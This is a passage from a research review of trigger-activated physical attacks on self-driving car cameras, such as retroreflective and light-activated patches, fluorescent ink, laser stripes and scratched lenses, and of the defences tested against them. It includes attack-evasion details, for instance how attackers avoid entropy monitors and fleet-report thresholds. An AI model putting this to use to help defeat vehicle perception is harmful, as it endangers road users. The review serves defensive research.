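The researchers added a quality gate that rejects a repair if it loses detections or adds false ones compared with the untreated image. Without the gate, the system's automatic choice of repair left only 30.4% of detections. With it, the figure was 60.8%, slightly better than with no repair. But the gate also relies on the clean image to decide which detections are right, and it returns to the untreated image whenever a repair does worse, so it could hardly have scored lower than no repair. A version that works without the clean image has yet to be built. For now, the part of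 the system that detects missing areas of the image looks more useful than the part that repairs them, because a car can slow down when an area is flagged as missing but has no reason to if that area has been filled with invented content.

### When somebody designs the contamination

Natural dirt lands at random and usually has to cover much of the lens before it causes serious errors. An attacker can choose the position, colour and shape of each mark so that a small or faint one causes much worse errors. In *Adversarial Camera Stickers* (2019), Li, Schmidt and Kolter put a mostly translucent sticker on the lens and made a classifier mistake one kind of object for another. *The Translucent Patch* (2021), by Zolfi and colleagues, extended the idea to object detectors, using a sticker that made the detector miss about 42% of stop signs while still finding nearly 80% of other objects.

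Later designs imitate natural contamination. AdvRain, which Guesmi and colleagues published in 2023, uses printed marks that look like raindrops. It reduced the average accuracy of two image classifiers by more than 40%. AdvLensPolluter, which imitates dirt, reduced accuracy by over 60% on the class it was designed to attack but had little effect on other classes.

That selectivity is a problem for detectors of natural dirt. They mostly measure how much of the image is affected and how strongly, on the assumption that the danger grows with both. That assumption is weak even for natural obstructions. In Aher's tests, the correlation between the health score and the object detector's performance was at least 0.93 for fog, rain and snow but only 0.25 for lens occlusion, because an obstruction does little harm unless it covers an object. A designed sticker, by contrast, causes a serious error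 with a small, faint mark. A monitor that tracks average detection performance would also register little change if only stop signs went undetected.

Marks that imitate raindrops also help the attacker if the software detects them, because it will report rain, and the car will wash its lens and keep driving. Only a check for marks remaining after the wash would reveal that they were not water.

There are also reasons to expect some success in detecting stickers. A sticker always stays in the same place in the picture, so software can collect evidence over hours instead of seconds. Das and colleagues' network often confused transparent soiling with other kinds, but it labelled only about 1.5% of transparent tiles as clean. The same network might well flag a designed sticker if it blurs or tints the picture as much as natural soiling does. An attacker who knew about the soiling software could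 design a pattern that fools the object detector and that the soiling software labels as clean. In Valeo's systems, object detection and soiling detection share the first part of the network, and nobody knows whether that would make such a pattern easier or harder to design.

Experiments could settle these questions, but the soiling studies from SoilingNet onwards and the work by Aher, Ma and colleagues, and Choudhry and Das did not test an obstruction detector against contamination designed to cause a particular error, or against an attack in its dormant state. Choudhry and Das come closest, but their obstructions are opaque, always visible and not designed to fool a particular model. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately.

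Many dormant attacks, such as a patch or a coat of ink on a traffic sign, never obstruct the camera, so there is no obstruction to detect even after the trigger arrives. A laser stripe does affect the image, but Aher's list of twelve problems does not include rolling-shutter distortion, and the other studies trained their software on dirt and water.

The scratched lens is the most interesting case because these detectors are meant to find damage on the lens, yet their current training data would probably not prepare them for this scratch. Kumar and colleagues simulate scratches by overlaying thin, sharp lines on the image, equally visible in any light. The scratch that He and colleagues studied is far out of focus and appears only as a streak beside a bright light. A detector trained to find sharp lines could miss the streak at night, and by day there would be no line for it to detect.

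A first test could run an existing soiling detector on the paired recordings that He and colleagues made, without a new attack. This would show how often the detector flags the active streak, how often it flags the dormant scratch, and how often it raises a false alarm when the cover is clean.

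## Tests of defences against attacks that stay dormant

A defence can find the perturbation while it is dormant and the camera's picture looks normal, or it can act once the trigger arrives, by blocking the effect, repairing the picture or raising an alarm. Nearly all tested defences take the second approach. Most of these have to run throughout every drive, and almost none of the frames they process will contain an attack, so the harm they do to ordinary pictures matters as much as the share of attacks they stop.

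### Using the physics of the light

Tsuruoka and colleagues designed DPR Shield, which uses two polarising filters to defend against retroreflective patches. A polarising filter passes only the part of the light that oscillates in one plane. One filter covers the headlight, and the other covers the camera and is turned at a right angle to the first. A retroreflective patch returns the headlight beam with its polarisation intact, so the camera's filter blocks it. An ordinary surface scatters the light and mixes the planes of oscillation, so some of the light reaches the camera and the sign stays visible.

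The filters were tested 15 metres from the sign, with patches that otherwise succeeded every time. With the filters in place, the stop-sign patch never succeeded against either a detector or a classifier. The speed-limit patch never succeeded against the detector, but still succeeded 25% of the time against the classifier. The "at least 75%" defence success in the paper's summary is the worst of these four results. The software read all the unpatched signs correctly with the filters in place. A single filter on the camera was much less useful, because it dims the whole picture instead of singling out the patch. The speed-limit patch still succeeded every time, and the stop-sign patch succeeded 4% of the time against one recognition system and 89% against the other.

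The main doubt is whether the defence works at long range. Road signs are themselves retroreflective, so crossed filters should darken the sign along with the patch. The software handled this at 15 metres, but a distant sign depends on that reflection to be visible, and the attack was strongest beyond 35 metres. The filters also leave the camera with about a quarter of the headlight illumination it would otherwise receive, because an ideal polarising filter absorbs half of an ordinary beam and the camera's filter halves the scattered light again. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest brighter headlights. They also found that the filters can turn a patch into a dark shape, which did no harm on a red sign but can still cause errors on a white one.

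An infrared-blocking filter would stop the infrared laser attack, but the camera would lose its night vision. Sato and colleagues therefore tried to detect the laser spot in the picture. Laser light reflected from a rough surface produces speckle, a fine grain of bright and dark dots, and an unfiltered camera records infrared light in a few false colours such as purple or orange. Their detector searches the sign for those colours and then checks whether the coloured area is unusually grainy.

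The test of the defence used 150 daytime and 150 night-time pictures from the outdoor experiments, half of them with the laser on. The defence recognised 96% of the attacks by day and 92% by night, and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the normal pictures by day and 6.7% by night. The paper's summary pairs the daytime detection rate with the night-time false-alarm rate. At the night-time rate, a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce about 20 false alarms during a ten-second approach to an ordinary sign. The defence uses colour ranges measured with the same camera that took the test pictures, and another camera model would need its own ranges.

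### Cleaning the picture or retraining the model

A more general approach is to remove the disturbance from each frame before the perception model receives it. He and colleagues tried this against their scratched-lens attack, using the distance model md4all and simulated streaks on recorded drives. They tested two existing programs for removing lens flare from photographs, since flare looks much like the streak from a scratch. At night, the programs reduced the attack's "farther" shift from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, but 30% to 45% of the shift remained. One program also erased real lights, including the headlights of the car whose distance the model was estimating.

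Flare removal was also slow. The distance model alone took 14.6 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor. Adding flare removal raised the total to about 50 milliseconds with one program and 170 with the other. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

He and colleagues also tested four programs that brighten dark pictures, reduce noise or raise contrast. None neutralised the attack, and the contrast program increased the night-time "closer" shift from 32.4% to 37.8%. The most successful program appeared to cut the "farther" shift from 23.0% to 15.9%, but it also moved the estimate 7.8% farther away when there was no streak. The two errors total 23.7%, so the car would be no better off.

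Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, did not solve the problem either. He and colleagues retrained md4all with random simulated scratches on about half of the pictures, then let the attacker design new scratches against the retrained model. At night, the "closer" shift was 33.5%, slightly larger than before, and the "farther" shift was 20.2%. Retraining also raised ordinary night-time error from 13.9% to 19.8%. An attacked vehicle would therefore seem about 40% too far away, compared with 37% before the defence. The paper does not report how the retrained model performed against the original scratches, so retraining may still offer some protection against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

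Fluorescent ink was equally hard to counter with general methods. Its developers simulated the attack on eight sign classifiers and tried five defences: smoothing the picture, compressing features, altering the input at random, adversarial training, and defensive dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. The attack success rate never fell below 96.72%. Dropout reduced it the most, by up to 2.44 percentage points, but left every classifier with less than 60% accuracy on normal signs. With accuracy that low, the success rate could exceed 96% only if it excluded signs that the classifier already misread without the attack.

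Side effects this large are not unusual. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested image defences on the distance estimates of OpenPilot, an open driver-assistance system, using attacks with no dormant state. Under the strongest attack, randomly altering each image cut the average error within 20 metres from 34 metres to 5. When the images contained only faint random noise, however, the same defence raised the error at 60 to 80 metres from 0.14 metres to about 24. A car that used it would misjudge distant vehicles on every drive, even if it never met an attack.

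A defence designed for one attack can avoid much of this drawback by changing only suspicious pictures. Guo and colleagues built one called GhostBuster against GhostStripe, their attack with flickering light. It first looks for places where the colour changes in the same direction along a whole row of the sign, as happens at the edge of a stripe. On signs from the road tests, this check detected 95.9% of the affected pictures and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the normal ones. A neural network trained for the same task made no errors on synthetic pictures but detected only 73.8% of the affected road pictures. The row check transferred better, probably because it is based on how the camera creates the stripes rather than on the look of the training pictures.

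GhostBuster then passes flagged signs to a second network trained to remove the stripes. After this repair, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the pictures it had misread, and the repair caused no errors on clean signs. The benefit varied more over whole drives. The classifier misread fewer than a fifth of the frames in 52.9% of drives, including 5.8% with no errors, but at least a fifth in the rest. Detection and repair together took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer of the kind used in autonomous vehicles, which is short enough to fit between two frames. Guo and colleagues intend the repair as a stopgap until a driver takes over. Flickering street lamps could in principle cause false alarms, though the team saw no such stripes on signs in a survey of city roads.

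### Certified defences

The defences described so far have only a measured success rate, which may not hold against a new attack. A certified defence also has a mathematical guarantee that, under stated conditions, no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer. Sato et al. and Tsuruoka et al. both tested PatchCleanser, a leading certified defence for classifiers.

PatchCleanser masks part of the image and runs the classifier, then repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions are close enough together that at least one mask completely hides a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch is. If the answers differ, a second round of masks helps to identify the answer that does not depend on the patch. PatchCleanser certifies an answer if the classifier gives it for every combination of two masks.

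PatchCleanser assumes that the classifier can still recognise a picture with two pieces missing. It usually can with a photograph of a dog, but a mask over the left side of the 3 on a 35 mph sign can make the sign look like it says 85. The classifier may then give the masked copies the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser certifies. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a stop sign as a yield sign in all 36 masked copies.

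They tested two mask sizes on signs with and without a simulated infrared spot:

| Mask size | Infrared spot | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence | Wrong answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| Smaller | Yes | 29% | 4% | 54% |
| Larger | No | 95% | 66% | 29% |
| Larger | Yes | 29% | 4% | 71% |

The paper's summary reports that PatchCleanser mis-certified at least 33.5% of cases. This is the average for the smaller mask over attacked and normal signs, and the rate for attacked signs alone was 54%. PatchCleanser's guarantee did not apply to the smaller mask, because that mask was slightly narrower than the infrared spot. But PatchCleanser certified even more wrong answers with the larger mask, which did cover the spot. On one set of attacked stop signs, the classifier read every sign correctly without PatchCleanser and none correctly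 with it.

Tsuruoka and colleagues got similar results with real retroreflective patches. PatchCleanser corrected none of the misread signs, and accuracy on unpatched stop signs fell from 100% to zero. Its guarantee is mathematically sound, but the main condition is that the classifier can still tell signs apart with large parts hidden. Traffic signs don't meet this condition, and meeting it may be impossible for two speed limits that differ in one digit.

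### Checking for consistency over time

A traffic sign normally keeps its meaning while a car drives towards it, so software can look for answers that change. Guo and colleagues tested a monitor that examines the classifier's last 45 answers, about a second and a half of video, and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the 45 answers that name sign *k*. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more signs. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

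The monitor almost always caught simpler versions of the flickering-light attack but often missed GhostStripe, because GhostStripe makes the car misread signs more consistently. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, the monitor missed 73.3% of attacks when the attacker chose which wrong sign the car would see and 55.6% when the attacker didn't. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5.3% cut the 73.3% to 30.3%. Cutting it to 13.4% took a rate of 19.5%, which is more false alarms than any driver would accept.

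The weakness is that entropy measures disagreement only within a short window. Suppose the software reads "stop" for two seconds, the trigger arrives, and it then reads "priority road" for two seconds. The entropy rises while the window contains both readings and returns to zero once it contains only the wrong one. A monitor that stored the earlier reading could still detect the contradiction. Ordinary noise does not easily explain two steady but incompatible readings of one fixed sign, and the dormant state has supplied the correct reading for comparison. In this respect a conditionally activated attack is easier to recognise than a patch that misleads the software from the first frame. The monitor would need an exception for electronic signs that change, and glare or a passing lorry can also change a reading abruptly.

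An attacker can avoid the abrupt change by activating the trigger before the sign is readable. With a retroreflective patch this happens automatically, because the headlights are on throughout the approach. In road tests, the stop-sign patch produced the reverse change, from errors in most frames beyond 35 metres to more correct readings close up. Software that detects the switch must still select one of the two readings. Selecting the more cautious one protects against a hidden stop sign but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car with a false one.

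*That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduced PercepGuard, which detects misclassification by checking whether an object's label is consistent with how it moves. If something labelled a pedestrian moves like a car, the label is probably wrong. This check does not help with traffic signs, because a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still and so would move through the camera's image in the same way.

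Radar could help with a scratched lens, where the label stays correct but the distance is wrong. In He and colleagues' clearest daytime recording, a car about 20 metres away appeared to be 26 metres away, but the error was small beyond about 30 metres. As the car moved from 30 metres away to 20, the estimated distance fell by only about four metres, as if the car were approaching at less than half its true speed. Radar measures closing speed directly, so it should reveal the error.

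Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) say in *AD²* that many consistency checks need a perception system's intermediate boxes or class scores, which end-to-end driving models don't provide. Their detector uses only the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views. It condenses each frame into a short list of numbers and uses a small neural network to look for disagreement between neighbouring cameras and between successive frames. It labels the current frames as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, electromagnetic interference, or false objects added digitally.

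The detector correctly labelled all 4,450 examples from a driving simulator. It took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics processor. CyberDet, an earlier and much larger detector, took 0.26 milliseconds and was right 98.1% of the time. The blur resembles the trigger of the sound-activated patch, but it was the easiest attack to recognise. A simple measure of sharpness detected it every time and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other examples.

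The perfect score is weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on real roads. The detector had trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, though on a different route, so the test doesn't show whether it would recognise a laser stripe or a streak caused by a scratch. Zero false alarms in 1,780 normal examples is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that upper rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

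### Comparing sensors and maps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a check that compares distances. It needs a LiDAR and two cameras, or three cameras, so that it can estimate the distance to each point in the scene in two ways. Two cameras see the same point at slightly different positions in their pictures, and the difference, called disparity, gives the distance:

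distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

The software calculates one disparity map from a pair of cameras and a second from the LiDAR or another pair, then subtracts one from the other at every pixel. Small differences are normal, but an attack that disturbs one of the sensors changes the distribution of the differences. By repeating the comparison with different combinations of sensors, a car with one LiDAR and *n* cameras can identify up to *n* − 2 sensors under attack and ignore them. Zhang and colleagues report that the method worked on real driving data to which they had added large bright spots and false LiDAR points.

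This check should catch the false surface that a scratched cover produced in the stereo camera, because a LiDAR would measure the true distance. It would probably miss most attacks on signs, which change how a sign looks but not how far away it is.

A second camera can help with signs if the attack depends on the first camera's timing or lens. Guo and colleagues expect their flickering light to fail against a camera with different specifications. But they note that some systems rank their cameras and use the lower-ranked ones only as backups. One open driving platform prioritises its telephoto camera when reading traffic lights, and long lenses were more vulnerable in Guo and colleagues' tests. They also discuss reading the rows in a random order, or replacing the rolling shutter with a global shutter, which prevents the stripes by exposing all rows at once. Both would require new camera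 hardware.

A detailed map that lists every sign does not depend on the trigger, and the fluorescent-ink paper recommends one. Guo et al. and Tsuruoka et al. object that such maps are expensive, cover limited areas and miss temporary signs. Tsuruoka et al. also cite a survey in which 12 of 13 large manufacturers relied on cameras alone to read signs. A map would still be useful where it exists, particularly on fixed shuttle routes, where few signs need mapping and the map is easy to keep up to date.

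### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design around it, and few of the studies tested this:

| Defence | Added computing time per frame | Result against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed polarising filters (Tsuruoka and colleagues) | None | Not tested |
| Infrared spot detector (Sato and colleagues) | Not reported | Not tested |
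| Flare removal (He and colleagues) | About 35–155 ms | Attack already worked without a redesign |
| Adversarial training (He and colleagues) | None while driving | Did not hold |
| Stripe detection and repair (Guo and colleagues) | 24.4 ms | Not tested |
| Entropy monitor (Guo and colleagues) | Not reported | Often did not hold |
| Two-frame detector (Sahu and colleagues) | 0.16 ms | Not tested |

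The defences with the best scores are mostly those that no informed attacker has tried to defeat. Sahu and colleagues argue that redesigning an attack to evade their defence would be difficult because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That may be right, but the third attack in their study is digital and doesn't have this limit. The filters have an advantage over the software because an attacker has to overcome a property of reflected light, not just a threshold. Even so, Tsuruoka and colleagues say that an effective attack may exist that uses the weaker reflection that remains.

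### Finding the perturbation before it activates

None of the defences in the table detects a dormant perturbation, partly because of how the attacks are designed. Many defences look for a region that changes the model's output, for instance by covering it and running the model again. A dormant patch is made to have almost no effect on the output, so covering it makes little difference. This may also be why patch detectors, which search an image for suspicious patterns, rarely flagged Liu and colleagues' laser-activated patch before the laser came on.

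Supplying the trigger on purpose seems more promising. Road authorities could film signs at night from a vehicle with its headlights on, run sign-recognition software on the video, and compare the results with daytime readings of the same signs. This should expose retroreflective patches, because the software would read the patched signs correctly only by day. An ultraviolet lamp would reveal fluorescent ink in the same way.

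For lenses, He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path rather than the distances calculated from the picture. A workshop could do this by moving a small bright light across the camera's view and looking for streaks that a clean cover doesn't produce. The workshop would not need to establish whether a scratch was deliberate, because a cover that produces such streaks needs replacing either way.

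These inspections work only if the inspector knows what kind of trigger to try. A patch that responds to coloured light may need a particular colour, and one that responds to sound or a laser has no effect unless the inspector also disturbs a suitable camera. For those attacks, detecting the trigger when it is used may be the only practical defence.

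## Measurements of the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness

An attacker can often make a physical attack stronger by making it easier to see, for example with a larger patch or a brighter light. A trigger should weaken this trade-off, because the perturbation only has to be strong during the attack. This is hard to confirm, partly because researchers measure stealth in four ways, and the same patch can seem stealthy by one measure but not by another. Researchers may ask people how natural an altered sign looks, calculate how similar the altered picture is to the original, check whether the perception model still works in the dormant state, or count the defences that the attack survives.

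### Ratings by people

In the most detailed test with people, Tsuruoka and colleagues evaluated the retroreflective patch by showing 60 pictures of a traffic sign to each of 50 participants recruited online. The sign was untouched in 12 pictures, had one of two retroreflective patches in 24, and in the other 24 had one of two older sticker patches, which the researchers had copied from pictures in the original papers. Each version appeared by day and at night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's position, and from 10, 15 and 20 metres away. Participants rated how far they agreed that the sign looked natural, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so higher scores mean the sign looked less natural.

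The untouched signs scored 1.81 on average, the retroreflective patches 1.94 and 2.04, and the older patches 3.69 and 4.19. However, these averages mix daytime pictures, in which the retroreflective patch is dormant, with night-time pictures, in which headlights activate it. Averaging the published scores separately gives a less flattering result for the attacker:

| Sign | Day | Night | Driver's view at night, 20 metres |
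|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| Retroreflective patch against a detector | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.21 |
| Retroreflective patch against a classifier | 1.94 | 2.14 | 2.82 |
| Older sticker patch A | 3.96 | 3.43 | 1.94 |
| Older sticker patch B | 4.11 | 4.26 | 3.97 |

By day, people rated both retroreflective patches almost the same as an untouched sign for naturalness. At night, the gap in ratings grew to 0.25 for one patch and 0.37 for the other. In the driver's view from 20 metres, both looked less natural than the older patch A, which was nearly invisible in the dark, while the retroreflective patches still reflected brightly. From the driver's position at night, the naturalness score of the patch used against a classifier rose with distance, from 1.94 at 10 metres to 2.82 at 20 metres. The stop-sign attack worked best beyond 35 metres in the road tests, but the rating study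 included no pictures from that far away.

The averages also don't show how many viewers found the patch very odd, which matters because one viewer's report is enough to alert a road authority. The overall gap between 1.81 and 2.04 could mean that everybody found the patch slightly odd, or that 93% of viewers rated it like an untouched sign and 7% gave it the worst score.

The researchers dropped 13 people, mostly for failing an attention check that asked about unnatural elements in an untouched sign. This may also have affected the scores by removing some people who are quick to see something odd in any sign. The remaining 37 judged still pictures on a computer screen and knew they were being asked about naturalness. A driver would look more briefly and with less suspicion, while a sign inspector could walk up and touch the surface.

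There is less evidence about appearance for the sound-activated patch. Zhu and colleagues camouflaged it to resemble a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character. Matching the picture's colours pixel by pixel tended to blur its outline, so they matched shapes and layout instead, using features from a trained neural network. Their evidence for this choice is a side-by-side comparison of the resulting patches. Their stealthiness study measures how often ordinary blur activates the patch by accident, not how the patch looks. The camouflage is meant to make the patch look innocent rather than to hide it, so people may still wonder why there is a cartoon on a stop sign.

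Jiang and colleagues also add terms to their search that keep the patch close to the sign's normal appearance, but they concede that SwitchPatch is less stealthy than RP2. Both older patches in the user study were RP2 designs, so if they are right, SwitchPatch would probably score about 3.7 or worse on the same scale, even with its coloured light off.

In their work on fluorescent ink, Yuan and colleagues compare eleven attacks in a table that marks each as invisible or not. The ink counts as invisible only while dormant. A yes-or-no entry doesn't show how close someone must stand to notice the dry ink, or how bright the glow looks to another driver.

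### Similarity scores

Similarity scores take less effort than user studies because a computer can calculate them. SSIM, a common score, compares brightness, contrast and local structure, while LPIPS compares features extracted by a neural network. Tsuruoka and colleagues scaled both so that 1 means identical pictures. The retroreflective patches scored about 0.60 on SSIM and 0.91 on LPIPS, while the older patches scored 0.47 to 0.50 on SSIM and 0.76 on LPIPS.

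SSIM and LPIPS both match human ratings in showing that the retroreflective patches are better hidden, but they otherwise predict those ratings poorly. People rated signs with these patches nearly the same as untouched ones, even though an SSIM of 0.60 suggests a large change. Of the two older patches, people found patch A more natural, but patch B has the higher SSIM, and their LPIPS scores are the same.

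He and colleagues use a simpler measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, for the streaks that a scratched lens produces:

similarity in decibels = 10 · log₁₀( (largest possible pixel value)² / mean squared difference between the pictures )

Higher values mean more similar pictures, and a fall of 10 decibels means the mean squared difference has grown tenfold. The measure requires a clean copy of the same frame, which a driver or a monitoring program doesn't have. It also gives every part of the picture equal weight, so a small mark that hides a stop sign can score better than harmless glare across the sky. The researchers argue that the streak is stealthy mainly because it passes for ordinary flare, which the measure doesn't capture.

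### Dormant accuracy and surviving defences

Dormant accuracy shows whether the vehicle's software would detect anything unusual before the trigger arrives, but an average can hide the conditions in which the patch is most likely to activate by accident. Zhu and colleagues simulated blur of different strengths and directions. Blur outside the intended range activated the patch in 1% of cases on average. Most of these blurs never activated it, but two with the intended direction and half the intended strength did so in 5% and 10% of cases. How often a real car would activate the patch by accident depends on how often its vibrations produce blur like those two.

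Dormant accuracy also needs a comparison with an unaltered object. In a test of SwitchPatch without coloured light, a detector read the patched stop sign correctly in 97.4% of frames in the afternoon, 83.8% at twilight and 7.0% at night. Jiang and colleagues attribute the night-time result to poor visibility, but they give no figure for an unpatched sign in the same darkness, so it is unclear how many of the errors the patch caused.

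Counting the defences an attack survives is the least informative measure, because the result depends on which defences the researchers choose. The fluorescent-ink attack survived five general-purpose methods (see the previous section). Jiang and colleagues tried the same five kinds against SwitchPatch and report that they reduced its success by 0 to 23%. The two teams share a member, which may explain the identical list. All five alter the picture or the model, and none was designed for light-activated patches. The retroreflective patch shows how much the choice matters, since it defeated a leading certified defence but mostly failed against a pair of polarising filters. A count also leaves out any harm a defence does to normal detection. Zhu and colleagues could weaken their own attack by compressing or smoothing the picture strongly enough, but the detector then became worse at finding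 ordinary objects.

### Making the scratch's streak more visible

A better test of the trade-off is to vary one attack's visibility and measure how its effect changes. He and colleagues did this with simulated streaks at night, using the distance model MonoDepth2 and scratches designed to make a vehicle seem farther away. With the default streak, the estimated distance rose by 10.43%, and the picture's similarity to the clean one was 28.50 decibels. With a streak four times brighter, the distance rose by 13.31% and the similarity fell to 21.84 decibels. The mean squared difference from the clean picture was therefore about 4.6 times as large, while the effect on distance grew by little more than a quarter.

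Doubling the width of the streak was a better bargain. The shift reached 12.81%, nearly as much, while similarity fell only to 26.38 decibels.

These gains are small compared with the variation between experiments. In the main experiment, the same model and direction gave a shift of 8.5%, about two percentage points less than the default in this test. Doubling the number of candidate scratches the search program evaluated raised the shift to 11.3%. An attacker could therefore gain almost as much from extra computing time as from a streak four times as bright.

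Adding scratches had a clearer effect, but only in one direction. These are the night-time results for the same model:

| Scratches | Shift when designed to look closer | Similarity | Shift when designed to look farther | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23.0% | 30.0 dB | +8.5% | 32.6 dB |
| 2 | −29.1% | 27.0 dB | +8.5% | 29.4 dB |
| 3 | −36.1% | 25.7 dB | +9.1% | 27.3 dB |
| 4 | −40.3% | 24.3 dB | +8.8% | 25.9 dB |

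Going from one scratch to four nearly doubled the "closer" shift but barely changed the "farther" shift, although the picture became visibly worse by about the same amount in both cases. More visible damage is therefore not a reliable sign of a more dangerous attack, and an inspector should not dismiss a single faint scratch because it looks minor.

### Patch size, light and number of goals

Patch size matters most when the classifier is hard to fool. Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated retroreflective patches of four sizes. On a stop sign, the smallest patch fooled the classifier in 70% of cases, one twice as large in 95%, and one three times as large in every case. On a speed-limit sign, even the smallest patch always succeeded. Splitting the stop-sign patch into several pieces might make it less conspicuous, but it also made the attack much less effective. At the smallest total area, the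 success rate fell from 70% with one piece to 5% with two and zero with three.

A larger area does not always make an attack more effective. In one digital test by Jiang and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 60.4% of cases using one region of the sign but 53.2% using another about a fifth larger, probably because the larger region covered a less useful part of the sign. Zhu and colleagues found that success against one detector rose in two jumps as the patch took up more of the image, which they link to the three scales at which that detector searches for objects. A patch also looks bigger as the car approaches, so a smaller patch should start to work later, leaving the attacker less time.

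The strength of the coloured light mattered even more for SwitchPatch. In digital tests with two colours and two goals, the attack on one detector met all the requirements in 0.3% of cases when both colours were at a quarter of full strength and in 84.7% at full strength. Dimming the light to avoid attention may therefore make the attack fail altogether. On the road, too much light also caused failures.

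Daylight weakens the effect of the coloured light that triggers the patch. At around 2 p.m., the physical patch hid the stop sign in 20.3% of frames and produced the intended wrong label in 1.2%. At around 5 p.m., the rates were 96.7% and 58.8%. At 8 p.m., they were 73.1% and 50.0%, but only 3.6% of cases met every requirement, including a correct reading without the coloured light. SwitchPatch therefore worked as a conditionally activated attack only at twilight. In the afternoon, the patch stayed dormant until triggered, but its effect was then too weak. At night, the detector usually failed to read the sign even without the trigger.

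The retroreflective patch and the fluorescent ink also become less effective in bright surroundings, mainly when used to hide or disguise a real stop sign.

A patch that serves several goals gives the attacker more choice but makes each goal harder to achieve. Jiang and colleagues tested this digitally on 100 images. They assigned a colour of light to each goal and counted a success only if the patch met all of the goals and stayed harmless in ordinary light. With seven goals, 4.7% of attempts succeeded, and with eight, none did. With three goals, they could raise the success rate for one by giving it more weight, but the rates for the others fell. One weighting achieved the first two goals in 61.6% and 84.3% of cases but the third in only 0.7%. Giving the third goal more weight raised its rate to 71.3% and reduced the others to 45.9% and 65.8%.

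### The chance of discovery

Zhu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both argue that an always-active patch is likely to be found because it affects every vehicle, but neither team measured how likely. A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that each vehicle has a chance *a* of exposing the patch while it is active and a chance *d* while it is dormant. If there are *A* active passes and *D* dormant ones, and the passes are independent, then:

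chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*A* × (1 − *d*)^*D*

Take 2,000 passing vehicles and a chance of 1 in 1,000 on each active pass. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Patch | Active passes | Chance of exposure per dormant pass | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 2,000 | No dormant passes | 86% |
| Attacker sends the trigger | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% |
| The same, but easier to find | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
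| The same, but much easier to find | 5 | 1 in 2,000 | 63% |
| Headlights supply the trigger | 600 | 1 in 100,000 | 46% |

A trigger that the attacker controls cuts the chance of discovery from about 86% to about 2.5%. Four fifths of the remaining risk comes from the 1,995 dormant passes, so the result depends mainly on how hard the dormant patch is to find. Discovery becomes about seven times as likely if either the dormant patch is ten times easier to find or the patch stays in place for ten times as many vehicles.

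SwitchPatch's chance of exposure is probably higher than 1 in 100,000, because the errors it causes while dormant could alone make a sign stand out in a manufacturer's records.

The headlight-activated patch benefits much less because the attacker can't limit its activation to five vehicles. If 600 of the 2,000 vehicles pass in the dark, the chance of discovery is still about 46%.

A trigger also does not reduce the risk of exposure per victim. The always-active patch affects up to 2,000 vehicles with two expected exposures, or one per 1,000 victims, while the triggered patch affects five vehicles with 0.025 expected exposures, or one per 200. The trigger therefore helps an attacker who targets particular vehicles but offers little to one who only wants to cause as many errors as possible.

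The usefulness of fleet reporting depends on how many reports it takes before somebody investigates. Suppose that a manufacturer, to filter out random errors, investigates a sign only after three separate vehicles have reported it. With the same numbers, the always-active patch still has about a 32% chance of reaching that threshold, but the triggered patch has about 1 chance in 400,000. The rule would therefore also filter out nearly all evidence of the triggered attack.

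Manufacturers should keep records of single unexplained misreadings, including the images, time, place and headlight state, and compare them with other vehicles' readings of the same sign. If the cars just before and after read it correctly, a single report is worth investigating. Targeted inspection would help even more than extra traffic. One inspection with a 50% chance of revealing the dormant patch would raise the overall chance of discovery from 2.5% to about 51%.

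The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If all 2,000 vehicles run the same software and it cannot detect the error, they will all miss it. A mix of makes on a street gives better protection than the same number of identical vehicles.

### Where the cost goes

Together, the experiments suggest that a trigger makes an attack less visible, but also less reliable and more dependent on timing and the attacker's presence. The measurements only partly support this.

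Presence is the clearest case. With the sound-activated patch hiding a stop sign at low speed, the trigger did not measurably reduce reliability, but it required extra equipment. A sound source less than 2 centimetres across was enough next to the camera, but at the roadside Zhu and colleagues needed a panel about 30 centimetres wide. This moves some of the attack's visibility from the patch to the sound source.

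Timing matters for every attack that adds light to the scene. Yuan and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the ultraviolet lamp only between 4 p.m. and midnight, when accidents are more common. Evening also suits the attack because the ink rarely hid a sign in brighter light in their experiments.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a dormant state makes a patch less reliable. Against the classifier VGG-16, SwitchPatch met both goals and stayed harmless without the coloured light in 95.9% of digital tests, so the dormant state barely reduced reliability. The patch did much worse against ResNet-50, mainly because the classifier read the sign correctly in only 74.9% of cases without the coloured light. A direct test would compare each patch with an always-active one of the same size designed against the same model. Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison and say their approach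 has no existing baseline.

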